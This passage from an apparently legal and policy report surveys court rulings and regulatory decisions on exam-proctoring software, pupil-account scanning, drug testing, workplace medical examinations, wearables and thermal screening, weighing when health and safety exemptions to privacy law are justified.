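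She recommended that McMaster get a written promise from Respondus to stop, and that the university drop Monitor if it did not get one. She also recommended that the vendor delete the recordings at least once a year, since they have little use after a course ends. The university had six months to report back on these recommendations.

### Amsterdam, Milan and Paris

European courts and regulators have reached different conclusions about similar exam-monitoring software, partly because they ruled at different stages of the pandemic and partly because they disagreed about biometric data.

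In 2020, student councils at the University of Amsterdam asked a court to stop the university from using the proctoring software Proctorio, a rival to Respondus. The Amsterdam District Court refused on 11 June 2020, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in June 2021. The university did not need students' consent because it could rely on its public task of holding exams and awarding degrees. The judges accepted that it had no suitable alternative for these exams during the pandemic. The district court also found that Proctorio did not process biometric data as the GDPR defines them, because it did not identify students by technical means. The rulings are therefore weak support for a university that uses facial recognition or could hold its exams in person.

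Italy's Garante took a stricter view of Bocconi University in Milan, which had used the same Respondus programs as McMaster, and fined it €200,000 in September 2021. It held that Respondus Monitor processed biometric data when it compared students' faces, and that no Italian law authorised this. The students' consent was not valid because they were in no position to refuse their university. The authority also found that Bocconi had told students too little about how the software analysed their behaviour, and had not adequately protected the data it sent to the United States. Bocconi had moved its exams online because of the pandemic, but that did not give it a legal basis for processing biometric data.

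On 14 December 2022, after exam halls had reopened, the administrative court in Montreuil, France, suspended a plan by the University of Paris 8's distance-learning institute to supervise exams with software called TestWe. Students had challenged the plan with the support of La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group. The judge found serious doubt that constant monitoring of students' bodies and sounds complied with the GDPR's rule that organisations collect no more data than they need. Serious doubt is enough for an urgent interim order like this one, which is not a final ruling that such software is illegal. The court suspended the plan even though the students had enrolled in a distance course, which made the argument for remote exams about as strong as it can be without a pandemic.

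### The Spanish decisions

Spanish universities responded differently to the pandemic. In May 2020 the University of Granada prohibited proctoring tools, including facial recognition, in remote assessment, according to a file that the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, compiled on complaints about another university. Granada's ban is useful evidence on whether such tools were necessary, because it had to assess its students under the same emergency. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, which teaches online, first used facial recognition in an online exam in January 2022, according to the file of a sanction proceeding before APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority.

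The two authorities disagreed about when biometric data become a special category under the GDPR. The AEPD had argued in 2020 that this happens only when an organisation uses the data to pick one person out of many. An exam system usually only confirms that the person at the desk is the student who enrolled. LetsLaw's *Facial Recognition* explains that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, resolved the dispute by including data used to confirm an identity. A university therefore now needs one of the exceptions in Article 9.

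The AEPD applied this view to the Valencian International University. Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams* describes a system that, beyond checking identity, continuously analysed students' faces, recorded their screens, detected which programs were running and used a second camera to look for other people or forbidden materials. The university said it pseudonymised the data and deleted them quickly, but conceded that the system posed a high risk to students' rights.

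Press reports of the ruling appeared on 3 June 2025, according to the OECD's *AEPD Bans AI-Based Facial Recognition for Online University Exams in Spain* (2025), and the authority announced the fine that November. The total was €650,000, according to MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025). A notice from ANECA, Spain's national quality agency for universities, has a higher figure in its headline, *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric data* (2026), but the two fines it lists, €300,000 and €350,000, add up to €650,000.

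According to ANECA, the authority rejected consent because students had "no real and effective alternative" to the software, which was the only way to take an online exam. This suggests that a university offering a genuine choice might be in a better position. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, reports that the AEPD would accept facial recognition for online exams only if students could choose to sit them in person and the processing was proportionate. Privacy International describes the result more broadly, as a ban until a specific law sets out when universities may use the technology and with what guarantees. A university that relies on choice alone is therefore taking a risk.

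ANECA has since made data protection a condition of accrediting degrees. Exam monitoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the agency requires universities that use biometric tools to prove they have assessed the impact on fundamental rights and registered the assessment with Spain's AI supervisor. The Act does not impose this duty until December 2027, so if ANECA keeps its requirement, universities will have to comply earlier to get their degrees approved.

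### Room scans in the United States

Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University, objected to a different part of the process, the room scan. In January 2021 he challenged a line in a course syllabus that let staff ask students to show their surroundings, and the professor removed it. On the morning of a test that February, the university emailed him that a proctor would check his surroundings anyway. He replied that he had confidential tax documents out and too little time to put them away. The proctor asked him to scan his bedroom, and he did, in less than a minute and perhaps as little as ten seconds. Other students could see such scans, and the university's vendor kept a recording.

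In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that scanning a student's home for a remote exam was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by government, including public universities. Cleveland State argued that scans were routine and that nobody else had complained. Judge J. Philip Calabrese answered that a practice does not become reasonable because most people put up with it, especially inside a home.

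He then applied the "special needs" doctrine, which allows the government to search people without a warrant or individual suspicion for purposes other than ordinary law enforcement. It works somewhat like a safety exemption, and courts have used it to uphold drug tests of railway workers. To apply it, a court weighs the privacy interest, the nature of the intrusion, the government's concern and how well the search addresses that concern.

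The university won on only one of the four factors, its legitimate interest in honest exams. The scan was brief, but a bedroom is at the core of what the amendment protects, and Ogletree had only about two hours' notice. The evidence of effectiveness was also thin. Faculty members could decide whether to use proctoring tools, students could leave the camera's view and look at notes in another room, and a paper or project might have made a scan unnecessary. The judge found that "sporadic and discretionary use" could not show that room scans were truly effective. A university with a consistent policy and figures on detected cheating might have a stronger case, though it would still be searching a home.

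The judge formally limited the ruling to Ogletree. *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ* (Cassulo, 2023) reports that the university may not scan his room without his express consent or without offering a reasonable alternative. Cleveland State appealed to the Sixth Circuit, so anyone citing the decision should check the case's later history. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private universities.

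### Universities as financial institutions

Students at private universities in Illinois sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, arguing that proctoring software had scanned their faces without the notice and written release the Act requires. Several universities used an exemption written for banks to get these suits dismissed before any court decided whether the software had done so.

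Title V of the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 protects customer information held by financial firms. The Illinois Act does not apply "in any manner" to the financial institutions that Title V covers. Federal law defines these institutions by their activities, which include lending, and universities make and administer student loans. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which was writing the privacy rules for lenders outside the banking system, said that many colleges appear to be "significantly engaged in lending funds to consumers".

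In 2022 federal judges dismissed claims against Northwestern, Bradley and DePaul universities and the Illinois Institute of Technology on this reasoning. The students objected that a university's business is education, but the judges gave weight to the commission's long-standing view and to the federal government's existing requirement that universities protect financial data under the 1999 Act. The words "in any manner" exempt the whole institution, not just its loan office.

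At least one judge was slower to accept the defence. In *Patterson v. Respondus*, also in 2022, the court at first declined to dismiss the claim against Lewis University, because whether a university lends on a significant scale is a question of fact that the students' complaint did not settle. The ruling is more about when a university must prove its status than about whether it could, so it gives students only limited help.

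The exemption protects the university but not its proctoring vendor, which students can still sue. The result is still odd, because a student's face scan has nothing to do with a loan and federal financial privacy law gives the student no equivalent right to refuse it. The financial exemption depends only on who holds the information, unlike the Illinois health care exclusion that covered nurses' fingerprints, which depended on what the information was for. The university therefore did not have to stretch the purpose of the scan to qualify.

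### False flags, illness and disability

Software that looks for unusual movement is likely to flag people whose conditions make them move unusually. Kosseim noted that some students with disabilities may move or speak involuntarily, and cited research suggesting that proctoring software flags people with darker skin more often. Respondus's own study found more errors for the darkest skin tones in poor light. A student with a bowel condition may need to leave the camera's view to use the toilet, which looks the same as leaving to read notes.

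The problem also affects people with temporary conditions. In October 2020 Brianna Hill, a law graduate, went into labour during the remote Illinois bar exam. She stayed in front of her camera until the session ended, because leaving its view could have counted as cheating.

False flags can also affect thousands of people. In California's remote bar exam of the same month, monitoring flagged more than a third of roughly 9,000 candidates, and reviewers cleared about nine in ten of those flagged. In August 2026, Qué!'s *La UNAM cazó a tramposos con IA y acabó acusando a inocentes* reported that AI monitoring of the online admission exam at Mexico's national university, UNAM, had led to false accusations against thousands of applicants, and that 40,000 would have to repeat the test. In *Los límites de la Inteligencia Artificial ponen en jaque los exámenes*, Toribio (2026) reported that Eduardo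 Backhoff, a specialist in educational assessment, had warned about the limits of such systems. As with drowsiness alarms, most flags may be false if real cheating is rare.

Human review reduces the harm but does not remove it, because a flagged student still has to explain the behavior. Someone with a tic disorder may have to describe it to an instructor who would not otherwise have known. Kosseim recommended giving students an informal way to challenge a flag before any misconduct process begins, and the right to have the flag and anything inferred from it deleted from their record.

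Students who want to avoid the software altogether may first have to disclose a health condition. McMaster provided human supervision over Zoom to students registered with its accessibility service, 34 in 2020/21 and 32 the following year. At the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, staff could check a student's identity manually, but only if the student justified the need. A system introduced to stop cheating thus leads the university to collect medical information too, and students who want to keep a condition private may put up with the monitoring instead.

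A right for every student to sit the exam in person, without giving a reason, would avoid most of this. It would not have helped Ogletree, who said that health problems affecting his immune system kept him off campus. Students like him need a remote alternative, such as a human supervisor on a video call or a different form of assessment. In defending its room scans, Cleveland State argued that automated proctoring is sometimes inappropriate for students with disabilities.

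### Scanning pupils' accounts for signs of danger

Many American schools monitor pupils for signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, a purpose that does fit a safety exemption. They use software from companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian. Gaggle scans the email, documents and chats in pupils' school accounts, including what they write at home. Its software flags worrying words and images for its staff to review. The company then alerts the school, or the police if it cannot reach anyone at the school in an emergency.

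Some of this monitoring also began as an emergency measure. Minneapolis's public schools signed up with Gaggle in spring 2020, when lessons moved online, and kept it after pupils returned to classrooms.

Schools often cite the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, which requires schools that receive federal discounts on internet access to have an internet safety policy that includes "monitoring the online activities of minors". These schools must also filter out obscene images, child sexual abuse images and images harmful to minors.

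The Act's monitoring requirement does not oblige schools to read pupils' documents for signs of depression. The Act does not define monitoring, and a teacher who walks around the computer room is arguably doing it. It defines a minor as someone under 17, so it gives schools no reason to scan the accounts of pupils aged 17 or over. Congress added that nothing in the Act requires "the tracking of Internet use by any identifiable minor or adult user". Schools that use software to send a named pupil's messages to a reviewer therefore do so by choice.

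But the Act does not forbid such software, and a school that misreads the Act has little reason to discover its mistake. In 2022, after questioning four vendors, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey urged the Federal Communications Commission to clarify how far the monitoring duty goes.

**Evidence of lives saved.** Gaggle says it has saved thousands of lives. It bases the figure on alerts that looked serious, and nobody knows how many of those pupils would otherwise have died. Individual cases are harder to dismiss. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an alert from school software led police to a girl in Neosho, Missouri, who had taken an overdose. The same article reported that police woke another girl's family over an old poem.

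In a 2023 RAND Corporation study based largely on interviews, some school staff believed that alerts from monitoring software had identified pupils they would have missed. The study found little research on how accurate the software is or whether it prevents suicides. A school cannot easily run its own trial, because suicides are too rare in any one district to show a difference.

**False alarms.** The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the monitoring software Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Many parents would accept that rate if the other alerts included pupils in real danger and each alert led to a quiet conversation with a counsellor.

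Some alerts lead to hospitalisation or custody. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years resulted in 72 involuntary hospitalisations. The count doesn't show how many of these protected a child and how many only frightened one. In 2023, a 13-year-old in Tennessee spent a night in custody after making an offensive joke in a school chat. Gaggle also flags nudity and drug use, which schools may treat as matters of discipline. LGBTQ pupils have feared that an alert would reveal their sexuality to their parents, and Gaggle flagged words such as "gay" and "lesbian" until 2023.

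The alerts are themselves sensitive records. When the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked for records about monitoring in Vancouver, Washington, the school district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. Some were about depression and suicidal thoughts, so the release exposed the writing that the software had flagged as most worrying.

In August 2025 current and former pupils sued the Lawrence school district in federal court, arguing that constant scanning violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. Some were art students whose photographs the software had treated as nudity. The family of the Tennessee girl has also sued her school system.

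These pupils have a harder case to make than Ogletree did. He was an adult, and Calabrese distinguished his case from decisions upholding suspicionless drug tests in schools, where the state has temporary custody of children and their privacy interest is weaker. Schools also own the accounts they scan, and preventing a suicide is a far more important purpose than preventing cheating in a chemistry test. But the scanning continues at home, outside the school's custody, and covers every pupil all year. Calabrese's question about effectiveness also applies, and a district that keeps no record of what its alerts led to will struggle to answer it.

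## Occupational health: tests, wearables and medical data

The special needs doctrine, which Judge Calabrese applied to Cleveland State's room scans, lets American authorities search people they do not suspect of anything. Courts developed much of it in drug-testing cases. The government defended the first of these tests by citing fatal train accidents. Thirteen years later, the Supreme Court approved tests for members of a school choir.

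### Drug tests, from train crews to choirs

A drug test that the government carries out or orders is a search under the Fourth Amendment, and a search normally requires some suspicion of the person. In *Constitutional Analysis of Suspicionless Drug Testing Requirements*, a report for Congress, Carpenter (2014) explains that courts consider an exception only when a special need makes it impracticable to require a warrant or individual suspicion. They then weigh that need against the privacy of the people tested.

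In 1989, in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, the U.S. Supreme Court found such a need in railway safety. Federal rules required blood and urine tests of crews after certain accidents, and allowed breath and urine tests of workers who broke certain safety rules. Regulators had found that over eight years, workers impaired by alcohol or drugs had caused 45 accidents and incidents, in which 34 people died. The justices added that railway workers expect less privacy because the state already regulates their industry closely for safety.

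The U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* on the same day, by five votes to four. The Customs Service was testing employees who sought promotion to posts where they would intercept drugs or carry firearms. Nobody had found a drug problem among them. The head of the service believed it was "largely drug-free", and no more than 5 of 3,600 employees had tested positive.

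The majority upheld the tests anyway, because an impaired officer with a gun could kill someone and a drug user might be open to bribery. Justice Kennedy compared the tests to airport searches, which had found 42,000 firearms among more than 9.5 billion passengers. He wrote that finding few offenders is a sign of success when the aim is to deter people. That is a fair point about airports, where searches began after a wave of hijackings, but applied generally it makes a testing programme almost impossible to discredit, because supporters could cite a low rate of positive results as proof that the tests work and a high rate as proof that there is a problem.

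Justice Scalia had voted for the railway tests but dissented here, calling the customs tests an "immolation of privacy and human dignity in symbolic opposition to drug use". He also predicted that the argument would spread, since it applied equally to drivers, construction workers and school crossing guards. The majority declined to rule on testing employees who would handle classified material, because it was unclear whether everyone on the service's list was likely to see any.

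Next, in *Vernonia School Dist. 47J v. Acton* (1995), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld random drug tests of school athletes in an Oregon town. The trial court had found a serious drug problem in which athletes were the leaders, and there was medical evidence that drugs put athletes at particular physical risk. But the justices relied most on the school's custody of its pupils. The safety argument had shifted from protecting others, such as a drunk train driver's passengers, to largely protecting the athletes from their own drug use.

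In *Board of Education v. Earls* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a much wider programme in Tecumseh, Oklahoma, by five votes to four. The school district tested every pupil in competitive extracurricular activities for drugs, including those in the choir, the band and the academic team. The pupils argued that these activities were not dangerous. Justice Thomas replied that the safety interest was substantial "for all children, athletes and nonathletes alike", since drugs can kill any child who takes them.

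Justice Ginsburg, who had joined the majority in *Vernonia*, objected that this removed an essential part of the earlier decision. The risk of an overdose exists for every schoolchild, so the argument would justify testing the whole school. The evidence was also weaker than in *Vernonia*, because Tecumseh's superintendent had reported that drugs were not a major problem. The district argued that its pupils faced special dangers because members of Future Farmers of America have to restrain animals weighing up to 1,500 pounds.

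The Tecumseh school district kept drug test results in separate confidential files and did not give them to the police. Its only punishment was to limit pupils' activities after repeated positive tests. These safeguards helped the district win, because the majority concluded from them that the invasion of privacy was not significant. Strict limits on data protect the people tested, but they also make it easier to test more people. A drafter should therefore limit both the use of the results and the group tested.

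### Where the argument failed

The U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine in *Chandler v. Miller* in 1997, five years before *Earls*. Georgia required candidates for high state office to pass a drug test, arguing that drug use casts doubt on an official's judgment and undermines public trust. Eight justices struck the law down, and Justice Ginsburg wrote that the need was "symbolic, not 'special'". Georgia had shown no "concrete danger" and admitted it had no reason to suspect its officials of using drugs. It also let candidates choose the test date within a 30-day period, so most drug users could abstain beforehand.

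The lack of a known drug problem cannot fully explain the result, because the Customs Service had none either. The Court reasoned that customs officers are exposed to smugglers and hard to supervise, whereas the press and public watch candidates closely. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, found this strange, since colleagues and supervisors watch railway workers too. The more convincing difference is the danger of the work, since customs officers carry guns and a commissioner of agriculture usually does not.

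In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine. The hospital ultimately aimed to protect mothers and babies, but it worked with the police and used the threat of arrest to push women into treatment. The Court looked at how the programme used the results and found that it served law enforcement. Chan Robles' *Drug Testing* places the case in the series of drug-testing cases.

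States have also tried to drug-test people who apply for welfare. Michigan argued that its tests would reduce child abuse, but a federal judge noted that lawmakers had not designed the benefit for that purpose, and that the same reasoning would let the state test every public school pupil's parents. Florida originally passed positive results to its child abuse hotline, whose records the police could see. A federal appeals court held in December 2014 that Florida's law was unconstitutional. Carpenter notes that the courts in the Florida case recognised only two special needs for drug tests, dangerous jobs and the care of schoolchildren. The Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs* explains that a general wish for honest or efficient public employees has usually not been enough to justify testing.

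So the doctrine limited testing when a government could not name a physical danger that the test would reduce, or when it gave the results to the police. It limited the testing of children much less, because almost anything bad for a child can be described as a safety risk.

### Medical examinations of employees

The Fourth Amendment restricts private employers' searches only when the government orders or directs them. The main federal limit on private employers' medical testing is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which covers employers with at least 15 employees. The Act does not count a test for illegal drugs as a medical examination, so it leaves ordinary workplace drug testing largely to state law. It limits other tests that reveal a worker's health much more strictly.

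An employer may not require a medical examination before offering someone a job. After the offer it may do so if it examines all entering employees, according to the statutory text on GovInfo. Once the person starts work, any required examination must be "job-related and consistent with business necessity" under the provision in Corada's *Medical Examinations and Inquiries*. This rule protects every employee, disabled or not. According to a federal manual reproduced in Corada's *Employee Medical Examinations and Inquiries*, a problem with performance or safety can justify an examination, and so can the need to check that people in physically demanding jobs are still fit. The examination may cover only what matters for the job.

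The employer must also keep the results on separate forms and in separate medical files. Corada's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the ADA* sets out this rule and its few exceptions. Supervisors may learn what restrictions a worker needs, first-aid staff may learn of a condition that might need emergency treatment, and officials checking compliance may see relevant information. A supervisor can therefore learn that a crane operator must not work nights without learning that the reason is epilepsy.

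Many wearables would be hard to use under these rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, says in its fact sheet *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024) that an employer may be conducting a medical examination if it uses a device to collect information about physical or mental conditions. Its examples include blood pressure monitors, eye trackers and EEGs, which measure electrical activity in the brain. If the employer asks workers about their medication while setting up the device, it may also be making an inquiry about disability.

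Apart from examinations justified for a specific employee, the fact sheet lists three exceptions:

- a federal safety law or regulation requires the examination;
- the employee holds certain positions affecting public safety, such as police officer or firefighter;
- the examination is a voluntary part of a health programme that is reasonably designed to promote health or prevent disease.

A mining company that made every driver wear a fatigue headband would have trouble justifying it under this list. The EEOC links business necessity to an assessment of a particular employee with a medical condition, but the company would be monitoring every driver because anyone can get tired. The company could rely on the manual's broader wording about fitness for physically demanding jobs, or argue that a device that detects only sleepiness does not test for a medical condition. Either argument might succeed,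 but both are weaker if the device also records heart rate or sleep history.

The EEOC also gives examples of how an employer might misuse the data. It could infer from heart rate and temperature that a worker is pregnant and dismiss her, or predict menopause and refuse a promotion. It could track a worker to a dialysis centre at lunchtime and ask why she was there. Each of these could break discrimination law even if the employer had collected the data lawfully. Some sensors are also less accurate on dark skin, so a decision based on their readings could discriminate by race. Even where an employer may lawfully require a device, a worker might be entitled to an alternative because of disability, pregnancy or religion.

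The status of this fact sheet is uncertain. The EEOC (2024) announced it on 19 December, a month before the change of president, and in January 2025 the agency removed other guidance on AI from its website. The current commission may not agree with every example. But the fact sheet was never binding law, and the requirements on business necessity and confidential files come from the statute and the regulations, which remain in force even if the fact sheet is withdrawn.

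### Occupational medicine in the EU

The GDPR's exception for occupational medicine depends on a professional bound by secrecy. In many European countries this professional is an occupational physician, who examines the worker and tells the employer only whether the worker is fit, unfit or fit with restrictions. Similarly, an American supervisor may learn only of a restriction.

The EU's Court of Justice examined a difficult version of this arrangement in case C-667/21, decided in December 2023. A German medical service assessed people's fitness for work on behalf of health insurers. One of the people it assessed was an employee of its own IT department who was on long-term sick leave. A doctor at the service obtained information from the employee's doctor and wrote a report. After the employee learned of this, a colleague in IT found the report in the archive and sent him photographs of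 it. He claimed €20,000 in compensation.

The court held that the medical exception could apply even though the service was also the man's employer, because it acted as a medical service, not as his employer, when it assessed him. The GDPR did not require the service to keep his data from all his colleagues, although national law could, and the service still had to keep the data secure. It needed one of the ordinary lawful bases in Article 6 in addition to the exception in Article 9. This last requirement matters most for anyone relying on a medical exemption, because a medical purpose alone is not enough.

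The ruling is less reassuring about the separation of roles. An employer that also runs a medical service has to keep the two functions apart, but in this case a member of the IT department could open a colleague's medical report.

### Nurses' fingerprints in Illinois

*Mosby*, the case of the nurses whose hospitals scanned their fingers to open medication cabinets, concerned one sentence of the Illinois biometric statute. That sentence excludes information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" or, in its second half, information that anyone gathers, uses or keeps for treatment, payment or health care operations under HIPAA.

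The nurses said they had never received the notices or signed the releases that the Act requires. According to Midpage's case summary, *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*, they argued in the appellate court that the sentence excluded only patients' information and information that HIPAA protects, and that their fingerprints were neither. The hospitals relied on the word "or" and on the fact that securing medicines is part of treating patients and running a hospital. The appellate court agreed with the nurses.

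The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 30 November 2023. It read the sentence as describing two separate categories, only the first of which depends on the information coming from a patient (Maatman and Zmick, 2023, *Illinois Supreme Court Endorses Broad Interpretation Of The BIPA's “Health Care Exception”*). It interpreted the mention of HIPAA as a reference to that law's definitions of treatment, payment and operations, so the nurses' fingerprints did not themselves have to be HIPAA-protected. According to Sidley's *In a Win for Defendants* (2023), this was the first time the court had adopted the defendants' reading of the Act.

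The court's reading fits the grammar better. The hospitals also had a serious safety reason for the scans, since they need to know who takes controlled drugs from a cabinet. But the nurses were not asking them to stop scanning. A hospital could have given written notice, obtained releases and published a deletion schedule while keeping the same locks. The exclusion removed those duties even though complying with them would not have made the cabinets less secure. If the legislature had excused hospitals only from duties that interfere with patient care, it could have protected the nurses as well as the medicines.

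Later defendants have tried to apply the exclusion to uses further from patient care. The payroll argument in *Townsend* failed because the judges tied "operations" to what makes an organisation a health care provider. The eyewear cases are less settled. Some months before the Supreme Court decided *Mosby*, a federal judge dismissed a suit over Christian Dior's online tool for trying on sunglasses, reasoning that sunglasses are medical devices that protect the eyes. The July 2026 appeal ruling on Gunnar Optiks makes it harder for defendants to win such cases without evidence that the scan served treatment. A hospital that wants to rely on *Mosby* should therefore be able to say which part of patient care each scan supports. A fingerprint reader on a medicine cabinet would qualify, but one on the staff canteen's till probably would not.

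### Temperature checks during the pandemic

In 2020 many employers, schools and airports began taking the temperature of everyone who entered. The EEOC had long regarded taking an employee's temperature as a medical examination, but it accepted the practice because of the pandemic, as long as employers kept the readings confidential.

Thermal cameras measure skin temperature, and their readings vary with the weather, recent exercise and distance from the lens. The US Food and Drug Administration warned in March 2021 that they may give inaccurate readings when operators scan several people at once, which was their main appeal at busy entrances. Even accurate readings would have missed many infections, because people can pass on the virus without a fever. In a 2020 study of Swiss army recruits with confirmed infections, a 38°C threshold would have missed most cases.

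Screening at American airports found very few cases of COVID-19. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, officials checked 766,044 arriving travellers for fever and other symptoms between January and September 2020. They referred 298 for further assessment and tested 35, of whom nine had the virus, or about one confirmed case for every 85,000 travellers. The figures combine temperature checks with questions and do not show how many infected people the screening missed, so they cannot be used to measure the accuracy of the thermometers.

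In April 2022, Belgium's data protection authority fined Brussels Airport €200,000 and Charleroi Airport €100,000 for using thermal cameras to pick out passengers with a temperature above 38°C. It also imposed a €20,000 fine on a company that questioned some of these passengers in Brussels. The authority found that the airports had no valid legal basis for processing health data, because they relied on an official protocol that did not have the force of law. The airports appealed, and the Brussels Market Court annulled the fines in December 2022. The authority's decisions are therefore weak support for the claim that such checks are illegal, and anyone citing them would need to read the court's reasons first.

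A French ruling from June 2020 is more useful to a drafter. The town of Lisses had put a fixed thermal camera in a municipal building, where people could choose to check their own temperature and nobody recorded the result. It also had staff use portable cameras on pupils and teachers in schools, and sent home those with a high reading. The Council of State let the town keep the fixed camera but ordered it to stop using the portable ones, because the town was using them to process health data without a legal basis. The equipment was similar, but in the schools officials saw the readings and acted on them.

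A temperature reading is also easier to limit than contact-tracing data, because it is useful for only a few hours. An employer that kept a year of readings would struggle to explain what danger this prevented.

### What employers see from wearables and safety cameras

Whether an exemption should cover a health and safety device depends at least as much on what the manager sees as on what the device detects, which is what vendors usually advertise.

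The Canadian company Fatigue Science sells a fatigue-monitoring watch to mining companies and other employers of shift workers. The watch estimates the wearer's alertness with a model that grew out of US Army research, and displays a warning when the estimate falls too low. The company's main product, Readi, does not need the watch. According to Ballot Jones, Readi predicts fatigue from a worker's schedule, some demographic details and possibly a sleep survey, using patterns from more than five million recorded sleeps. The employer's dashboard can show which groups carry the most risk, and whether a few individuals account for much of it.

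The vendor presents this as better for privacy and claims it will "keep unions happy", because workers do not have to wear anything. Ballot Jones worries that data protection laws may restrict only the direct collection of biometric data and miss such predictions. The Illinois Act has this gap, but the gap is smaller in the EU, where a fatigue score attached to a named worker is personal data however the software produced it.

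Readi also weakens the case for more intrusive devices. If a schedule predicts much of the fatigue, an employer can run the model on a proposed roster and change the shifts that score badly before anyone works them, without knowing which workers will be tired. The model cannot account for a driver who was up all night with a sick child, so a company might still need an alarm in the cab, but it would have much less need for a list of tired employees.

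**Brain signals.** SmartCap, headgear that detects fatigue from brain signals and also collects location, now belongs to the Canadian company Wenco International Mining Systems. A Saudi company makes WakeCap, a smart helmet that tracks location and activity on building sites, and promises "profit-impacting" data in its marketing. Ballot Jones argues that SmartCap could probably produce such data too, though its promotional material does not mention it. This is plausible for location, which both products record, but it doesn't follow that a manager could learn anything about profit from brain signals.

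The employer sees at least the fatigue information and may see the location. A buyer should ask whether a supervisor receives a continuous reading for each worker or only an alert when someone is close to falling asleep, and whether the location function can be turned off. The American companies Muse and Neurable market their brain-reading productivity devices mainly to individuals but also to teams. An employer would need a justification other than safety for these devices, because preventing distraction at a desk does not protect anyone's life. Ballot Jones adds that managers may misread the signals, which measure brain activity during a task, not effort or skill. Employers in California may not collect neural data at all.

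**Posture and protective equipment.** Intenseye's software can flag "ergonomic deviations" as small as a change in wrist angle, and managers see the results on a dashboard. Similar software can check whether people are wearing helmets or have entered a forbidden area.

For most of these purposes, a manager does not need to know which worker was involved. If workers on one packing line keep bending badly, the table is probably too low, and a manager could see that from a weekly count by workstation. Someone standing under a suspended load needs an immediate warning, which a loudspeaker can give. Named records are mainly useful when the employer wants to retrain or discipline an individual, and it should have to justify that separately. Ogletree Deakins also advises manufacturers to train supervisors not to treat AI scores as proof on their own.

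Ballot Jones found a note in Intenseye's data policy that customers may need to add "ensuring occupational health and safety" to the stated purposes of their cameras. The advice may be legally sound, since an employer should not use cameras for a purpose it has not announced. But a company can follow it by changing one line of a privacy notice, without assessing whether the new use is necessary. Intenseye also keeps data from situations its software identifies as hazardous and uses it to train its models, which helps the vendor but does nothing for the worker in the footage.

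Under American law, an employer that collects medical information through a wellness programme may generally receive it only in aggregate form that is unlikely to identify anyone. The programme must also be voluntary, but it is unclear how large a reward or penalty can be before it no longer counts as voluntary. In 2017 a federal judge found that the EEOC had not justified its rule allowing rewards or penalties of up to 30 per cent of the cost of an employee's health cover. The agency proposed a stricter rule in January 2021 and withdrew it within weeks. In 2022 Yale University settled a lawsuit over its programme, which had charged some employees $25 a week for not taking part.

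Wearables offered as part of such a programme fall under the same rules. According to Groom Law Group's *Wellness Programs Under Scrutiny in EEOC's New Wearable Devices Guidance*, the EEOC would likely include continuous glucose monitors, which an employee might think of as a personal health gadget. An employer-issued smart watch that everyone must wear does not qualify as voluntary, however useful its health advice.

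Headspace, a meditation app sold to employers, shows why aggregate reporting needs scrutiny. It also covers employees' families and has a chatbot with which users can discuss work stress or relationships. Ballot Jones reports that the company may use these conversations to improve the chatbot and for audits, and may share information on a "need-to-know basis". Its virtual reality app is not part of the employer package, but it collects eye and hand movements, and the privacy policy allows the company to share users' information with employers in some circumstances. Part of Headspace's fees depends on results such as employees' therapeutic progress, so it has a commercial reason to measure them. Employees who confide in the chatbot have to trust the company's policies, though none of this shows that any employer has read their conversations. In the EU, an employer could not replace the app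 with software that inferred stress from employees' faces or voices, because the Commission treats general stress monitoring as outside the medical exception.

### The Victorian inquiry

In May 2025, a committee of the Parliament of Victoria reported on its inquiry into workplace surveillance and recommended new state laws. It was particularly concerned about biometric data, because a worker can change a stolen password but not a face or fingerprint. It also warned about function creep, where health and safety tools come to be used for other purposes.

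The evidence for that warning was limited. Ballot Jones notes that the inquiry described such tools mostly in general terms, and that some of its examples, such as Fujitsu's software for analysing concentration, do not seem to have reached the market. Her survey of products fills part of the gap, but it relies on public sources, mainly vendors' material, so it cannot show what employers do with the data. A future inquiry could learn more by asking a sample of employers for their dashboard settings and access logs.

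Victoria's government responded with proposals in July 2026. Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) reports that under them, employers could collect biometric data only where there was no less intrusive alternative, and could not use biometrics to read workers' emotions. This would put a necessity test into the law, so a company could not justify a fatigue headband merely by showing that fatigue is dangerous. But a rule about biometric data would not cover Readi, which can rank tired workers using little more than their rosters. A University of Technology Sydney report, which the article also describes, recommends a broader federal rule that all workplace monitoring must be "fair and reasonable", with a right for workers to complain to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. That rule would also cover predictions, although employers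 would have to wait for decisions to learn what "reasonable" means.

A 2025 bill in New South Wales would instead use safety law to restrict digital systems, by requiring employers to ensure that the systems do not put anyone's health and safety at risk. Information Age reports that it would let unions investigate the systems. A union told the Sydney researchers that productivity monitoring at one warehouse had caused panic attacks before shifts. Under a rule like this, an employer that cited safety to defend such monitoring would also have to answer for the harm it caused.

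## Writing an exemption that stays narrow

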